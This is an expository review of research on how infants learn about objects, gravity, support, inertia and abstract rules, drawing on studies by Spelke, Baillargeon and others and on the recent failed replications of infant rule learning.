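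Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer (2020), in *Why Not Just Features?*, think this repair is unnecessary. They argue that infants could learn about features and where they occur without first dividing the world into objects, so it is unsurprising when infants fail to count the duck and the ball. Their account is simpler, but it has to explain why briefly seeing both toys side by side makes such a difference. Infants who see this learn nothing new about either toy's features, only that there are two things in two places at once, which object-based accounts treat as decisive.

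### Core knowledge since 2022

In *What Babies Know* (2022) and its précis (first published online in 2023), Spelke kept the object system and its principles but expanded the four domains of 1994 to six systems, for objects, places, number, shapes, agents and social beings. She now places all six between perception and belief. They are automatic and unconscious, as perception is, but they are also abstract and extend to things out of view, as beliefs do. They continue to work in adults. Children form most of their explicit concepts later, partly by using language to combine what the separate systems supply.

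This position is easier to defend than the one she held in 1994, since automatic knowledge need not be available to a two-year-old who has to search for a ball. But it also brings the object system closer to ordinary vision, and some vision scientists suspect that the system is just part of how people see and attend. Adults asked to follow several identical dots moving among others on a screen can do so while the dots pass briefly behind bars. They lose track if the dots shrink to nothing and grow back at the same places and times. Their tracking follows the rules of continuity even though they know that dots on a screen are not solid objects.

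## From 1992: gravity, support and inertia

In Spelke's falling-ball experiments, four-month-olds did not react to a ball that hung in the air with nothing under it, but six-month-olds looked longer at it. Infants therefore seem to learn or develop something about gravity at around five months. They might acquire one general law, that anything without support speeds up towards the ground, or separate expectations about dropped balls, balls on slopes and boxes on tables, each at its own age. A law that took effect everywhere at once would look like an innate principle maturing, while separate expectations acquired at different ages would look more like learning.

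### A ball on a slope

In *Infants' Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion*, Kim and Spelke (1992) tested whether infants expect a ball to speed up as it rolls downhill and slow down as it rolls uphill. Sixteen seven-month-olds watched videos of a ball on a surface tilted at 30 degrees. Half habituated to the ball speeding up downhill, and half to the ball slowing down uphill. In the test, the slope ran the other way, so an infant who had watched the ball speed up downhill now saw it roll uphill, either slowing down, as a real ball would, or speeding up.

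The researchers filmed the impossible versions by turning the camera and the stripes on the wall behind by 60 degrees, so that a downhill slope looked uphill. A ball speeding up under ordinary gravity then seemed to speed up as it climbed. All nine adults who rated these videos found them unnatural.

An infant who noticed only whether the ball was speeding up or slowing down should have looked longer at the natural video, where the change of speed was new, than at the impossible one, where it was familiar. The seven-month-olds looked longer at the impossible video. Sixteen five-month-olds looked longer at the natural one, so they could evidently tell speeding up from slowing down, but they did not connect either with the direction of the slope.

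The seven-month-olds' result may mean only that they had begun to notice the direction of acceleration. A ball that slows down on its way up is accelerating towards the ground, just like one that speeds up on its way down. An upward acceleration would therefore have been new to them, whether or not they thought it was wrong.

Kim and Spelke's third experiment distinguished between these explanations. Infants habituated to a video of a ball rolling along a level surface at a steady speed, then saw a ball start from rest and speed up either downhill or uphill. The two test videos differed equally from the first, so the novelty of the acceleration could not explain longer looking at one of them. The eight seven-month-olds looked longer at the ball that rolled uphill, while the eight five-month-olds looked equally at both. A preference for upward movement does not explain this, because neither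 age group had looked longer at balls going up than down in the first two experiments.

The younger infants might have failed because they could not relate a video to real events. To test this, the researchers let eight more five-month-olds watch a real ball roll down a real ramp before showing them the videos. These infants looked longer at the ball going up, so they could tell up from down on the screen and match the video with what they had just seen.

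Kim and Spelke doubted that the seven-month-olds were reacting only to how rare an event was. Babies must see balls roll down more often than up, yet these infants showed no general preference for balls going up. This is evidence against infants merely tracking how often balls roll each way, but they could still have learned that objects left to themselves roll down. Kim and Spelke left open whether the new sensitivity comes from maturation or from experience with objects.

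### A ball that turns a corner out of sight

Spelke also tested whether infants understand inertia, in the everyday sense that a moving object does not suddenly change speed or direction unless something makes it. The balls in her earlier tests might have slowed down or bounced back, so in 1994 she and her colleagues used one that seemed to make a right-angle turn.

The infants looked down on what resembled a small billiard table, with a screen over its left half. A ball rolled diagonally from one of the right-hand corners and disappeared under the screen, which then rose to show it at rest in the opposite corner. Once the infants had habituated, the ball rolled diagonally from the other right-hand corner. The screen then rose to show it either in the corner on its straight path, where the infants had never seen it, or in its usual corner, which it could have reached only by turning.

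Infants of four and a half months looked longer at the ball in the new corner, as though only its position mattered. Infants of six, eight, ten and twelve months did not look longer at the ball that had turned either. Babies may find it hard to react to something odd when it is also familiar, so the researchers checked whether the method could detect such a reaction by placing a barrier in front of the usual corner. Six- and ten-month-olds then looked longer when the ball appeared there, beyond the barrier. They did not look even longer when the ball would have had to turn as well as pass through the barrier.

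In a final experiment, both corners were equally new to the infants because the ball had stopped against a barrier in the middle of the table during habituation. The researchers then removed the barrier. Infants of four and a half and six months still showed no preference. Eight-month-olds spent 58% of their looking time on the ball that had turned. Ten-month-olds spent 54%, which was not reliably more than half.

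Baillargeon had seemed to find that infants grasp inertia at a younger age. Infants of four and six months expected a wagon to continue in a straight line behind a screen, but the wagon ran on a brightly coloured track, which may have shown them where it would go. Spelke concluded that expectations about inertia develop slowly from the second half of the first year, and that asking when infants acquire the principle may be the wrong question. People, animals and machines change direction by themselves, and falling leaves and slamming doors seem to, so inertia is a less dependable guide to how things move than continuity.

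### Off the edge

Seven-month-olds' success with slopes could still have come from knowing a general law of gravity. In *Perception and understanding of effects of gravity and inertia on object motion*, Kim and Spelke (1999) tested this by cutting the ramp in half. On video, a ball rolled off the edge and either fell in a natural curve, continued in a straight line through the air, or turned and dropped straight down. The researchers produced the straight-line path by running the ball along fishing wires that did not show on the video, and the straight drop by editing.

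Across five experiments, 52 seven-month-olds showed no reliable preference for either unnatural path over the curve. In one version, the researchers added a hand that caught the ball, as in the 1992 videos. In another, they habituated the infants to a falling ball so that both test paths would be new. Neither change produced a reliable preference. An infant with a general law of gravity should have noticed a ball rolling on through empty air. Infants make an exception for things that move by themselves, but here a hand visibly released the ball or tapped it to set it going.

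Kim and Spelke acknowledged that infants might prefer curved paths, which would hide their reaction to the other two. No experiment can measure that preference separately, because no single setting makes all three paths natural. The failures are more convincing because infants of the same age succeeded with slopes, in tests that used the same method and very similar videos.

Two-year-olds looked longer when the ball turned at the edge and dropped straight down, but not when it rolled on through the air. Kim and Spelke also asked older children which video was "silly". Ten of the thirteen three- and four-year-olds who answered chose the straight drop over the natural curve. Children of this age were less consistent about the ball that floated on. In one version, eight called the floating ball silly and eight called the natural one silly. In another, eight chose the floating ball and four the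 natural one. Five- and six-year-olds chose the floating ball by eleven to four. The tendency to call the floating ball silly was reliable only when Kim and Spelke pooled the older group with the younger children who had split eight to four, leaving out those who had split evenly. The age at which children start to find a floating ball odd is therefore uncertain, though it seems to be after three.

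The researchers also had children predict where a ball would land. Each child watched a real ball roll down a ramp into the experimenter's hand, then pointed to the hole where they thought it would have landed. One hole was straight below the edge, one was where the ball's curved path would have ended, and one was farther out. All 24 children aged two, three and four chose the hole straight below. Five-year-olds were divided, and seven of the eight six-year-olds chose the hole at the end of the curve.

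Children thus become sensitive to inertia before gravity when they watch a ball move, but show the reverse order when they predict its motion. A difference in difficulty between the tasks would not explain this, because children would then do worse on the harder task for both principles. Kim and Spelke suggested that people use different knowledge to judge motions they can see than to work out motions they cannot see. The difference exists as early as age two and persists in adults, who often recognise a natural path when they see it but draw a wrong one. The researchers concluded that knowledge of gravity and inertia grows piece by piece over the first six years, rather than as one law that children apply everywhere.

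### Searching below a tube

Two-year-olds expect a dropped object to fall straight down even when they can see a tube leading elsewhere. In the tubes task, which the psychologist Bruce Hood introduced in 1995, an experimenter drops a ball into an opaque tube that runs diagonally down to a box on one side. Two-year-olds look in the box directly below where the ball went in. Tecwyn and Buchsbaum (2018), in *Hood's Gravity Rules*, define this "gravity error" as the expectation that an unsupported object will fall straight down, whatever blocks or diverts its path. *What factors really influence domestic dogs' (Canis familiaris) search for an item* (2023), a study of dogs in the same kind of task, reports that of ten two-year-olds in Hood's study, nine made the error on the first trial, eight on the second and nine on the third, even though the ball ended up in the same box every time and the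 children found out where it was after each attempt.

Hood and colleagues report that two-year-olds did better when the ball seemed to travel up the tube, so the mistake has something to do with falling. If children assumed that things travel in straight lines in any direction, they should have done just as badly when the ball went up. In a version with an S-shaped tube, children repeatedly searched directly below the bend, although the ball could not have crossed the space in between without being seen.

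This counts against Spelke's claim that continuity remains central to people's thinking about objects, because the children preferred a straight drop to a connected path. An expectation they probably learned seems to have overridden one she thinks is innate. But the evidence is not decisive. Hood and colleagues point out that the tube test may not separate the effects of solidity, gravity and straight paths, which is one reason they turned to the simpler test with a shelf and cups. A two-year-old may also not understand that a tube guides whatever goes into it.

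### From touching to balancing

If infants acquire separate expectations about gravity, each should have its own developmental history. Baillargeon and her colleagues traced one in detail by showing infants a hand releasing a box in various positions next to a platform. In *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Infancy*, Baillargeon (2002) describes how infants begin with a crude rule and then add one variable at a time, where a variable is a feature they use to predict what will happen.

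At three months, infants expect a released box to stay up if it touches the platform anywhere, and to fall if it does not. Girls at about four and a half months, and boys at five to five and a half, begin to consider the type of contact and expect the box to stay only if it is on top of the platform. At about six and a half months, infants also consider how much of the base rests on the platform. At about twelve and a half months, they consider the box's overall shape, and expect a lopsided box to stay only if more of it is on the platform than off.

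In an invented example, a researcher releases a box 20 centimetres long in four positions. In the first, it is in the air beside the platform. In the second, it is against the platform's side, with nothing below it. In the third, it is on top, but only 3 centimetres of its base are on the platform. For the fourth, the researcher uses an L-shaped box of the same length. Its low arm, 14 centimetres long and 3 high, lies on the platform, and its tall end, 6 centimetres wide and 30 high, sticks out over the edge. In this last case, 70% of the base is on the platform but about 80% of the box is off it. All four boxes would really fall. Baillargeon's account gives these expectations:

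| Where the researcher lets go | 3 months | 5½ months | 6½ months | 12½ months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the air | falls | falls | falls | falls |
| against the platform's side | stays | falls | falls | falls |
| on top, 3 cm of the base on the platform | stays | stays | falls | falls |
| on top, L-shaped box with its tall end off | stays | stays | stays | falls |

If hidden supports keep every box up, a three-month-old should look longer only at the box in midair, while a one-year-old should look longer at all four. If the researcher removes the supports and the boxes drop, infants with mistaken expectations should find ordinary events surprising. A three-month-old should look longer when the box against the platform's side falls, and a baby of six and a half months should look longer when the L-shaped box tips over.

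These reactions to possible events are mostly predictions, because researchers have usually tested impossible events. For support, the best evidence comes from a box balanced on its middle third, which infants find odd at seven and a half months. According to Baillargeon, they learn at about eight and a half months that support under the middle can be enough. Preliminary results from her laboratory also suggested that infants of six and a half months expect a box to stay up when two thirds of its base is on the platform but not when only half is, and that they later learn that half is usually enough.

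Baillargeon thinks such mistakes show that infants form rules. Some critics had suggested that babies only store something like videotapes of past events and look longer when a new event matches none of them. She replies that babies who did this should not look longer at an ordinary event. In her example, infants of two and a half months watched a cylinder pass behind two screens joined at the top by a strip. They looked longer when it appeared in the opening below the strip, although a real cylinder would do so. The reply is strongest for events that babies often see. A box balanced on a narrow post is physically possible, but babies rarely see one, so a baby with only stored examples might also look longer at it.

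Her account also explains how infants could improve, since a baby who expects a box to stay and sees it fall has a reason to look for what made it fall. Margoni and colleagues likewise hold that surprise can prompt infants to revise their working model of the world.

Judging balance continues to improve after infancy. Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability*, asked adults and children of five and six whether a tilted object at a table's edge would fall to the floor or back onto the table. Both groups judged that objects would fall to the floor at smaller tilts than they really would. Their answers depended mostly on the object's centre of mass, the point at which its weight balances. Neither group distinguished between objects that had the same centre of mass but different heights. When the heights were the same but the centres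 of mass differed, adults distinguished between the objects and children did not. Simple computer models given only measurements of shape and tilt angle produced similar answers, so people may not need to imagine the fall to judge it. At about a year, infants make a rougher version of this judgement by comparing how much of a box is on and off the platform.

### A liking for things that rise

The infants' ages in these studies do not settle whether anything about gravity is innate, because even a three-month-old has seen many things fall. In *A spontaneous gravity prior*, Bliss, Vasas and colleagues (2023) tested chicks that had hatched in complete darkness and so had never seen anything move. Each chick spent 20 minutes in an arena with a screen at each end. One screen showed a red circle moving upwards and the other showed an identical circle moving downwards, both accelerating at the rate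 of a falling object. The 55 chicks spent a median of 60.5% of their time near the rising circle, where 50% would mean no preference.

Another 51 chicks saw circles that moved at a constant speed, and their median for the rising one was 63.2%. When both circles rose, one accelerating and one not, 48 chicks spent about equal time near each. The chicks did not seem to be fleeing from something that appeared to drop towards them, since only one of 31 chose a blank screen over the descending circle. The chicks had no visual experience, so the preference for rising things is innate in the sense that they had not learned it by watching things move. Bliss and colleagues think it helps a chick find living things, such as its mother, because few lifeless things keep going up by themselves.

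Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2026), in *Neural correlates of innate preference for upward motion*, recorded from 213 neurons in two young chicks, in a part of the forebrain that combines information from several senses. Forty of the neurons responded differently to discs moving up and down, and 31 of these responded more strongly to upward movement. The chicks also raised their heads when a disc rose, even if it was a colour that never brought food, but did not lower them when a disc descended. The activity of the forty neurons predicted the head movements better than chance.

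These recordings alone cannot show that the neurons' preference is innate. The chicks hatched in the dark but lived in ordinary light for more than a week before the recordings, although the researchers showed them only stationary discs during training. Earlier recordings in pigeons, owls and crows found more neurons that preferred downward movement. Kobylkov and Vallortigara suggest that chickens may differ because they live mostly on the ground. They tested only upward and downward movement, so they do not claim to have found neurons that detect living things.

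A chick can be attracted to rising things without having a concept of falling. To expect a box to fall, a chick or a baby has to notice that nothing is holding it up and predict what it will do next. The circles had no supports to lose, and the chicks only had to choose which one to approach. Their indifference to acceleration also suggests that they weren't using a concept of falling, because falling objects speed up. Seven-month-old humans noticed this relation between speed and direction on the slope. A chick looking for its mother would also approach a rising circle, so approaching one doesn't mean that the chick finds it surprising.

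If human infants have a similar bias, it could still make falling easier to learn about. Infants do not expect a box to fall when they have seen it move by itself. A baby who treated rising things as probably alive would set aside many apparent exceptions to the rule that unsupported things fall, and see a more regular pattern in the rest. Bliss and colleagues leave open whether human babies share the bias, and in Kim and Spelke's first two experiments infants showed no general preference for balls that rolled up.

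## From 1994: how infants form general physical rules

Even if infants could set aside everything that moves by itself, they would still have to work out a general rule about falling from the particular falls they see. In 1994 Baillargeon proposed that infants learn about every kind of physical event the way they learn about boxes on platforms, starting with a crude rule and adding one variable at a time. Looking-time experiments could show what infants expected at a given age, but, as Margoni and colleagues point out, such results usually reveal little about how infants acquired those expectations. Baillargeon and her collaborators therefore tried to teach infants rules that they would normally learn months later.

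### Learning about height again and again

Height is a variable for screens because an object behind a screen sticks out above it only if the object is taller. Adults who know that height matters for screens also know that it matters for jars and lids, but infants seem to learn this separately for each.

Baillargeon describes an experiment that she and Susan Hespos ran with infants of four and a half months. A gloved hand lowered a tall cylinder with a knob on top into a container until only the knob showed. One container was as tall as the cylinder. The other was half as tall, so the cylinder could not have fitted inside. The infants looked about equally at both events. For other infants, the researchers cut away the bottom and back of each container, leaving a curved screen, and the hand lowered the cylinder behind it. These infants looked longer when the short screen hid the cylinder.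 Infants also noticed the problem with a complete container when the hand lowered the cylinder behind it. They could evidently compare the heights, but did not do so when the cylinder went inside the container. Infants of five and a half and six and a half months also failed with the containers, but those of seven and a half months succeeded.

A container turned upside down becomes a cover. Nine-month-olds looked longer when a tall object vanished inside a short container, but not when a short cover hid the same object. At about twelve months, infants notice that a short cover cannot hide a tall object. *Object Individuation and Physical Reasoning in Infancy* (Baillargeon, Stavans and colleagues, 2012) puts the age for tubes at about fourteen and a half months. Infants consider height behind screens from about three and a half months, so they take about eleven months to consider it with containers,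 covers and tubes as well.

Baillargeon explains the delays by supposing that infants sort events into categories, such as occlusion, containment, covering, support and collision, and that for each category they record only the details that have helped them predict its outcomes. If so, infants should miss a change in a detail they do not record. Baillargeon's *Infants' Physical World* (2004) reports a test of this. A hand lowered a tall cover either in front of a short object or over it, then took the cover away to reveal an object as tall as the cover. Eleven-month-olds noticed the change in height only when the cover had been in front of the object, whereas twelve-month-olds noticed it in both cases.

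These categories may still influence adults. In one experiment, adults watched many rectangles move behind screens or into containers and looked for small changes in shape. With screens, they spotted changes in height and width equally well. With containers, they were better at spotting changes in width, which determines whether an object will fit. According to *Cross-linguistic regularities and learner biases reflect “core” mechanics*, most of them never noticed that the display contained two kinds of event.

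Carey had argued that ordinary learning should happen piece by piece. Infants do learn about height this way, but some of what they know earlier doesn't seem to be learned piece by piece. At about two and a half months, they react to certain impossible events involving occlusion, containment and covering. For example, they look longer when a hand lowers an object into a container, then slides the container away to reveal the object standing where the container had been. Baillargeon doubts that such young infants have seen enough events of each kind to learn every outcome separately. She thinks they more likely apply innate principles to the few details they record.

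### Surprised by an ordinary event

Yuyan Luo and Baillargeon found that infants of two and a half months look longer when a cylinder appears below a strip joining two screens. The infants first watched the cylinder move back and forth behind a wide screen. The researchers then removed the middle of the screen, leaving two screens that were either separate or joined at the top by a short strip. In both cases, a real cylinder would come into view in the gap. One group of infants saw it appear in both cases, and another group never saw it appear.

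The infants who saw the cylinder appear looked longer when the screens were joined, while those who did not see it appear looked longer when the screens were separate. A preference for one arrangement cannot explain this, because the pattern reversed between the groups. The infants seem to have treated the joined screens as a single thing and expected anything behind it to stay out of sight. At about three months, infants begin to consider whether there is a gap along the bottom edge, and then expect the cylinder to appear below a strip that joins the screens at the top. Until they learn about height a few weeks later, they still expect the cylinder to stay hidden when the strip is at the bottom, even if the cylinder is taller than the strip.

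Luo and Baillargeon found a stranger pattern with transparent screens. Out of the infants' view, a hand lowered an object behind a clear plastic sheet edged with red tape. The infants then saw the sheet with either the object or nothing behind it. Infants of six and a half and seven and a half months looked longer when the object was missing, as an adult would, but seven-month-olds looked longer when they could see it. Baillargeon proposes that younger infants do not see the clear plastic and take the tape for an empty frame. At seven months they begin to see the plastic, and their rule for screens leads them to expect it to hide the object. Within about two weeks they learn that some screens are transparent.

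She worked out this explanation after an unexpected result, and a reversal at a single age could be chance. But Scott Johnson and Richard Aslin had independently found that infants get better at perceiving transparent surfaces at about seven months. The explanation also implies that better eyesight can temporarily make an infant's expectations less accurate.

### What everyday life shows a baby

If infants learn each variable from experience, the age at which they learn it should depend on when they encounter events that show its effect. Baillargeon suggests that this is why infants don't consider how much of a box rests on a platform until they are about six and a half months old. Their parents put plates on tables and bottles on counters, and these almost never fall. Once infants can sit up and put things down for themselves, they see some objects stay and others fall.

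Infants also need to be able to compare the relevant sizes. Luo and Baillargeon found that five-month-olds could tell whether a cylinder was taller than a screen beside it, but apparently could not remember exactly how tall the cylinder was once it had gone behind the screen. To learn about height in containers, a baby would therefore have to see the object standing next to the container before it goes in, but parents usually put objects straight in. Width is easier to compare because anyone lowering an object into a cup holds it just above the opening, and infants consider width in containers at about four months, well before height. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on guesses about what parents do, which Baillargeon did not support with counts of events in babies' homes.

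It does predict, however, that if infants lack a variable only because they have not seen suitable events, showing them such events should be enough to teach it.

### Learning by explaining

Baillargeon thinks infants learn these rules through explanation-based learning, an idea the computer scientist Gerald DeJong had developed for machines. A learner uses what it already knows to explain a few examples, and keeps in its rule only the features that the explanation needs. Baillargeon and colleagues describe the process as starting when infants notice that events they had represented in the same way turn out differently. Infants then look for a condition that goes with each outcome, perhaps using statistical learning. Next they try to explain the link using what they already know about objects. Wang (2019), in *Regularity detection and explanation-based learning jointly support learning about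 physical events*, adds a last step, in which infants check the candidate rule against one or more new examples before adopting it.

Suppose a baby who knows nothing about height and covers sees different lids go over a toy duck. Sometimes the duck disappears, and sometimes its feet still show. The baby looks for a difference and finds that the duck disappears under lids taller than itself. The lids may have differed in colour too. But the baby already expects solid things to keep their size and not to pass through one another, and these principles explain why height should matter but not why colour should. The baby discards colour, tries the height rule on a cup going over a block, and keeps the rule if it works. From then on, the baby compares heights whenever one thing goes over another.

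Infants can also learn through repetition alone. Laura Kotovsky and Baillargeon repeatedly showed infants of five and a half months a cylinder that rolled into a toy bug and sent it halfway along a track. The infants later looked longer when the bug went all the way to the end. They had learned how far this bug goes, but repeating the same event could not teach them that bigger objects push things farther. Baillargeon argues that to learn this, they would need to see different objects push things different distances. In her view, infants look for a general rule only when an outcome has puzzled them.

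### Teaching a rule in the laboratory

Su-hua Wang and Baillargeon tested the proposal in 2008 with infants of about nine months, about three months before infants usually consider height in covering events. In each teaching event, a hand tipped a cover forward to show that it was hollow, stood it next to a tall object, and then lowered it over the object. A tall cover hid the object completely and a short one left part of it showing. After two or three pairs of tall-cover and short-cover events, the infants saw a new tall object disappear under a new cover, which was either tall or short. They looked longer when the cover was short, including when the researchers waited 24 hours between the teaching and the test.

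The researchers then tried to block the learning by removing one condition at a time. In one version, the object was short enough to disappear under both covers, so there was no difference in outcome to explain. In another, the cover never stood beside the object, which made their heights hard to compare. In a third, false bottoms made every cover equally shallow inside. A tall cover still hid the object and a short one did not, but a viewer who had seen the false bottoms could not explain why. Infants showed no sign of learning in any of these versions.

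The false bottoms give the best evidence that infants need an explanation to learn a rule. Height predicted the outcome as reliably as before, so infants who were only tracking correlations should have learned the rule. But the false bottoms might have drawn the infants' attention away from the covers' heights and toward the insides. These are also null results, and infants may fail to learn for many reasons, though the researchers had predicted each failure.

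Baillargeon and DeJong (2017), in *Explanation-based learning in infancy*, taught a different rule to 260 infants of eleven and twelve months. Infants this age expect a box to stay up if half its base is on a platform, even when the box is lopsided. In the teaching events, a hand released a lopsided box with half its base on the platform. The box stayed up when its larger end was on the platform and fell when its smaller end was. The infants then saw a new lopsided box resting on a new support. Twelve-month-olds needed two pairs of teaching events to learn that the bigger part of the box has to be on the support, and eleven-month-olds needed three. Infants again failed to learn the rule when the events did not include contrasting outcomes.

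In an earlier version of this experiment, the researchers reversed the outcomes, so that boxes fell when the larger end was on the platform and stayed up when it was not. Infants of eleven and eleven and a half months did not learn the reversed rule. According to Baillargeon, they might have explained the ordinary outcomes by weight, since a large end hanging in the air should pull the small end up with it, but could not explain the reversed ones. Ten-month-olds do use weight to predict collisions. After holding a heavy cylinder and a light one, they did not find it odd that only the heavy one could push a box, whereas infants who had held two light cylinders looked longer at the same event. But Baillargeon concedes that a purely statistical learner might also fail to learn the reversed rule, because by eleven months it would already have seen lopsided things fall in the usual way.

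It is unclear how much the height lessons taught infants. *Inducing Infants to Detect a Physical Violation in a Single Trial* (2005) describes eight-month-olds who saw a short cover stand in front of a tall object, then go over it and hide it completely. They already considered height when one thing stood in front of another, and seeing the two side by side once was enough for them to find the hiding odd. They had seen no contrasting outcomes from which to form a rule about covers. So infants may already be able to work out that a tall object cannot fit under a short cover, and need only a reason to compare the two. This agrees with Baillargeon's view that the principles come first, but it suggests that learning a variable is more like learning what to attend to. The lopsided boxes are better evidence of a new rule, because continuity and solidity alone do not determine which way a box will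 tip.

### Abstract beliefs that come before particular ones

Explanation-based learning begins with general principles that the infant already has. In hierarchical Bayesian learning, the learner can acquire general beliefs as well as particular ones, and sometimes acquires the general ones first. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability, and raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted what the learner saw. In the hierarchical version, some hypotheses are about individual cases and others are about what those cases have in common.

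The philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of bags of marbles illustrates this. Suppose marbles come in ten equally common colours, and a learner does not know whether each bag holds a single colour or a random mixture. The learner draws two marbles from each of three bags, and each pair matches. If the bags were mixed, the chance of each match would be one in ten, and the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. A learner who started with even odds should now be 99.9% sure that every bag holds a single colour, after seeing only six marbles, but still has no idea what colour the next bag will be. The general belief becomes firm before the learner knows the next bag's colour because every bag provides evidence for it. In 2011 Noah Goodman, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum called this effect the "blessing of abstraction".

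Now take an invented learner in an unfamiliar place, who gives a probability of 0.9 to "all objects here fall the same way" and 0.1 to "each has its own direction". In either case, the chance that a direction is upward is 0.05. Before any object moves, the chance that the first one rises is therefore

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05.

The learner lets go of an object and it rises. Both hypotheses had given this the same probability, so the learner still holds them at 0.9 and 0.1. But if all objects here fall the same way, that way must be up, and the next object is certain to rise. If each has its own direction, the next one rises with a chance of 0.05 as before. The chance that it rises is now

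0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905.

One observation has reversed the learner's prediction about every other object in the place, because the learner was already confident (0.9) that the objects all behave alike, though not certain how. A learner who gave that belief a probability of only 0.1 would raise the chance that the next object will rise to 0.145. For the first learner, if a second object also rises, the probability that all objects behave alike goes up to 0.994. If the second object drops, the objects do not all behave alike, and the chance that a third will rise returns to 0.05.

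The learner could have got the 0.9 from experience of other places, just as it could learn from several bags that each bag holds one colour, so the 0.9 need not be innate. But to consider the hypothesis that all objects here fall the same way, the learner must already be able to pick out objects and compare the directions in which they fall. Spelke's argument that babies must divide a scene into objects before they can learn about them applies here.

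Some evidence suggests that infants learn in this way. In 2010 Kathryn Dewar and Fei Xu showed nine-month-olds a few objects from each of several boxes. The objects from any one box matched, for example in shape, but the shape differed from box to box. When objects then came out of a new box, the infants looked longer if they did not match. The infants had not seen what the new box held, so they must have learned something about boxes in general. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* (2010), Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz found that infants of about fifteen months also considered how an experimenter had picked the examples. Infants saw her take three blue balls from a box and make them squeak. If most of the balls in the box were blue, infants tended to expect a yellow ball to squeak too. If most were yellow, infants were less likely to try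 to make the yellow ball squeak, as though she must have picked out blue balls for a reason.

The teaching experiments are consistent with both this approach and explanation-based learning. A Bayesian learner who was confident about solidity would also learn nothing about height from events without contrasting outcomes, and would regard the height of a cover with a false bottom as irrelevant. It would start by giving the reversed rule for lopsided boxes a very low probability, and three pairs of events might not be enough to persuade it. Given enough pairs, a Bayesian learner would accept the reversed rule unless it had started by giving the rule a probability of zero, but a learner who needs an explanation would not accept it however many examples it saw.

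### Do infants abstract at all?

Both accounts assume that infants can take a relation from a few examples and apply it to things they have never seen. Sameness is the simplest relation to test. In 2015 Alissa Ferry, Susan Hespos and Dedre Gentner showed infants of seven and nine months pairs of toys that were either identical or different. After four pairs of one kind, the infants looked longer at a pair of the other kind, even when the toys were new to them. They did not generalise from a single pair, although earlier research had suggested they would. A related study found that three-month-olds succeeded after seeing two pairs alternately but not after seeing six.

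These results fit the idea that infants abstract a relation by comparing examples, and that too many examples make the comparison harder. But infants may only be noticing that two identical toys side by side look different from two unlike ones, as a symmetrical pattern looks different from a lopsided one. Even newborns respond differently to syllables in the patterns ABB and ABC, but not to ABA and ABC, so they may detect an immediate repeat without having any general idea of sameness.

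Infants' expectations about liquids are evidence closer to physics. In 2009 Hespos, Ferry and Lance Rips showed five-month-olds a glass of blue water, or a glass of blue solid that looked the same when still. When the glass tilted, the water's surface stayed level and the solid's surface moved with the glass. The infants then looked longer if the substance that had moved like a solid poured out, or if the one that had moved like a liquid tumbled out in one piece. In a second experiment, they expected an object to pass through the liquid but not the solid. So infants used the way a substance moved in the glass to predict how it would behave in other events, and must have connected these events to one kind of substance. This takes more than matching a scene to a stored copy, although they could have learned the connection from five months of baths and bottles.

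The best-known evidence that infants learn abstract rules comes from speech. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of three-syllable "sentences" that followed one pattern, either ABA, as in "ga ti ga", or ABB, as in "ga ti ti". They then played sentences made of new syllables. In each of three experiments, at least 15 of 16 infants listened longer to sentences with the pattern they had not heard. The infants could not have recognized the pattern from the sounds of the new syllables, so Marcus concluded that infants learn rules with variables, like those of algebra. He argued that simple neural networks could not do this.

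*The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams, 2018) pooled 63 earlier experiments on 1,318 infants. The average effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, far smaller than Marcus had found, and the results varied greatly. *Very young infants learn abstract rules in the visual modality* (Ferguson, Franconeri and Waxman, 2018) reported that infants of three and four months learned such patterns from pictures if the pictures in a sequence appeared in different places as well as at different times.

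Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) then tested the effect on a much larger scale in *ManyBabies 3*. Thirty laboratories in 16 countries played the same recordings to 839 infants aged five to twelve months, and the data from 650 were usable. The researchers fixed the analysis plan before collecting the data. Each infant heard two minutes of one pattern, then twelve test trials with new syllables. In simulations, this design detected an effect of 0.1 standard deviations 93% of the time.

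The infants showed no sign of having learned the patterns. On the first test trial they looked for an average of 7.3 seconds when the pattern was familiar and 7.7 seconds when it was new. By the last trial the averages had fallen to 5.3 and 4.9 seconds, as the infants lost interest in both patterns alike, which was expected. The researchers calculated that the data were about thirty times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. Only one of the 31 samples, a group of 15 infants, showed a reliable difference. Age, the number of languages an infant heard and the method of testing did not affect the results. One laboratory played the familiar pattern for four minutes by mistake, and its infants did not learn it either.

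The syllables differed from those Marcus had used, because some of his were particular to English. This is unlikely to explain the result, since a rule about any A and any B ought to work with any syllables that infants can tell apart. Four Dutch laboratories had also repeated one of his experiments with the original recordings and 96 infants, and found no effect. Wagner, Wermelinger and colleagues (2026), in *Stability in Infant Rule‐Learning?*, invited infants from one of the thirty laboratories back six months later. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, the 74 infants they could analyse on each visit averaged 0.499 on the first and 0.506 on the second. An infant's score on the first visit barely predicted its score on the second.

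A different method, in which the examples include exceptions, has produced positive results. In *The threshold of rule productivity in infants*, infants extended a rule to new cases when 11 of 16 examples had followed it, but not when 10 of 16 had. These numbers agree with a formula by the linguist Charles Yang, which predicts that learners keep a rule for *N* items if it has no more than *N* / ln *N* exceptions. For 16 items the limit is 5.8, so learners should keep a rule with five exceptions but not with six. A baby learning that things fall also meets exceptions, such as balloons, and a threshold like this would let the baby ignore a few of them. However, the evidence comes from language, and nobody has shown that infants treat exceptions to physical rules the same way.

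The failure to confirm Marcus's finding weakens Baillargeon's account less than it weakens the idea that infants extract abstract patterns from whatever they hear. In her account, infants look for a rule when similar events have different outcomes, and they need prior knowledge to explain the rule. An infant who hears "fekafe", however often, has no outcome to predict and nothing to explain. The result also doesn't affect the evidence about liquids, because infants may have learned about them over months, and an experimenter could not teach them the same thing in two minutes.

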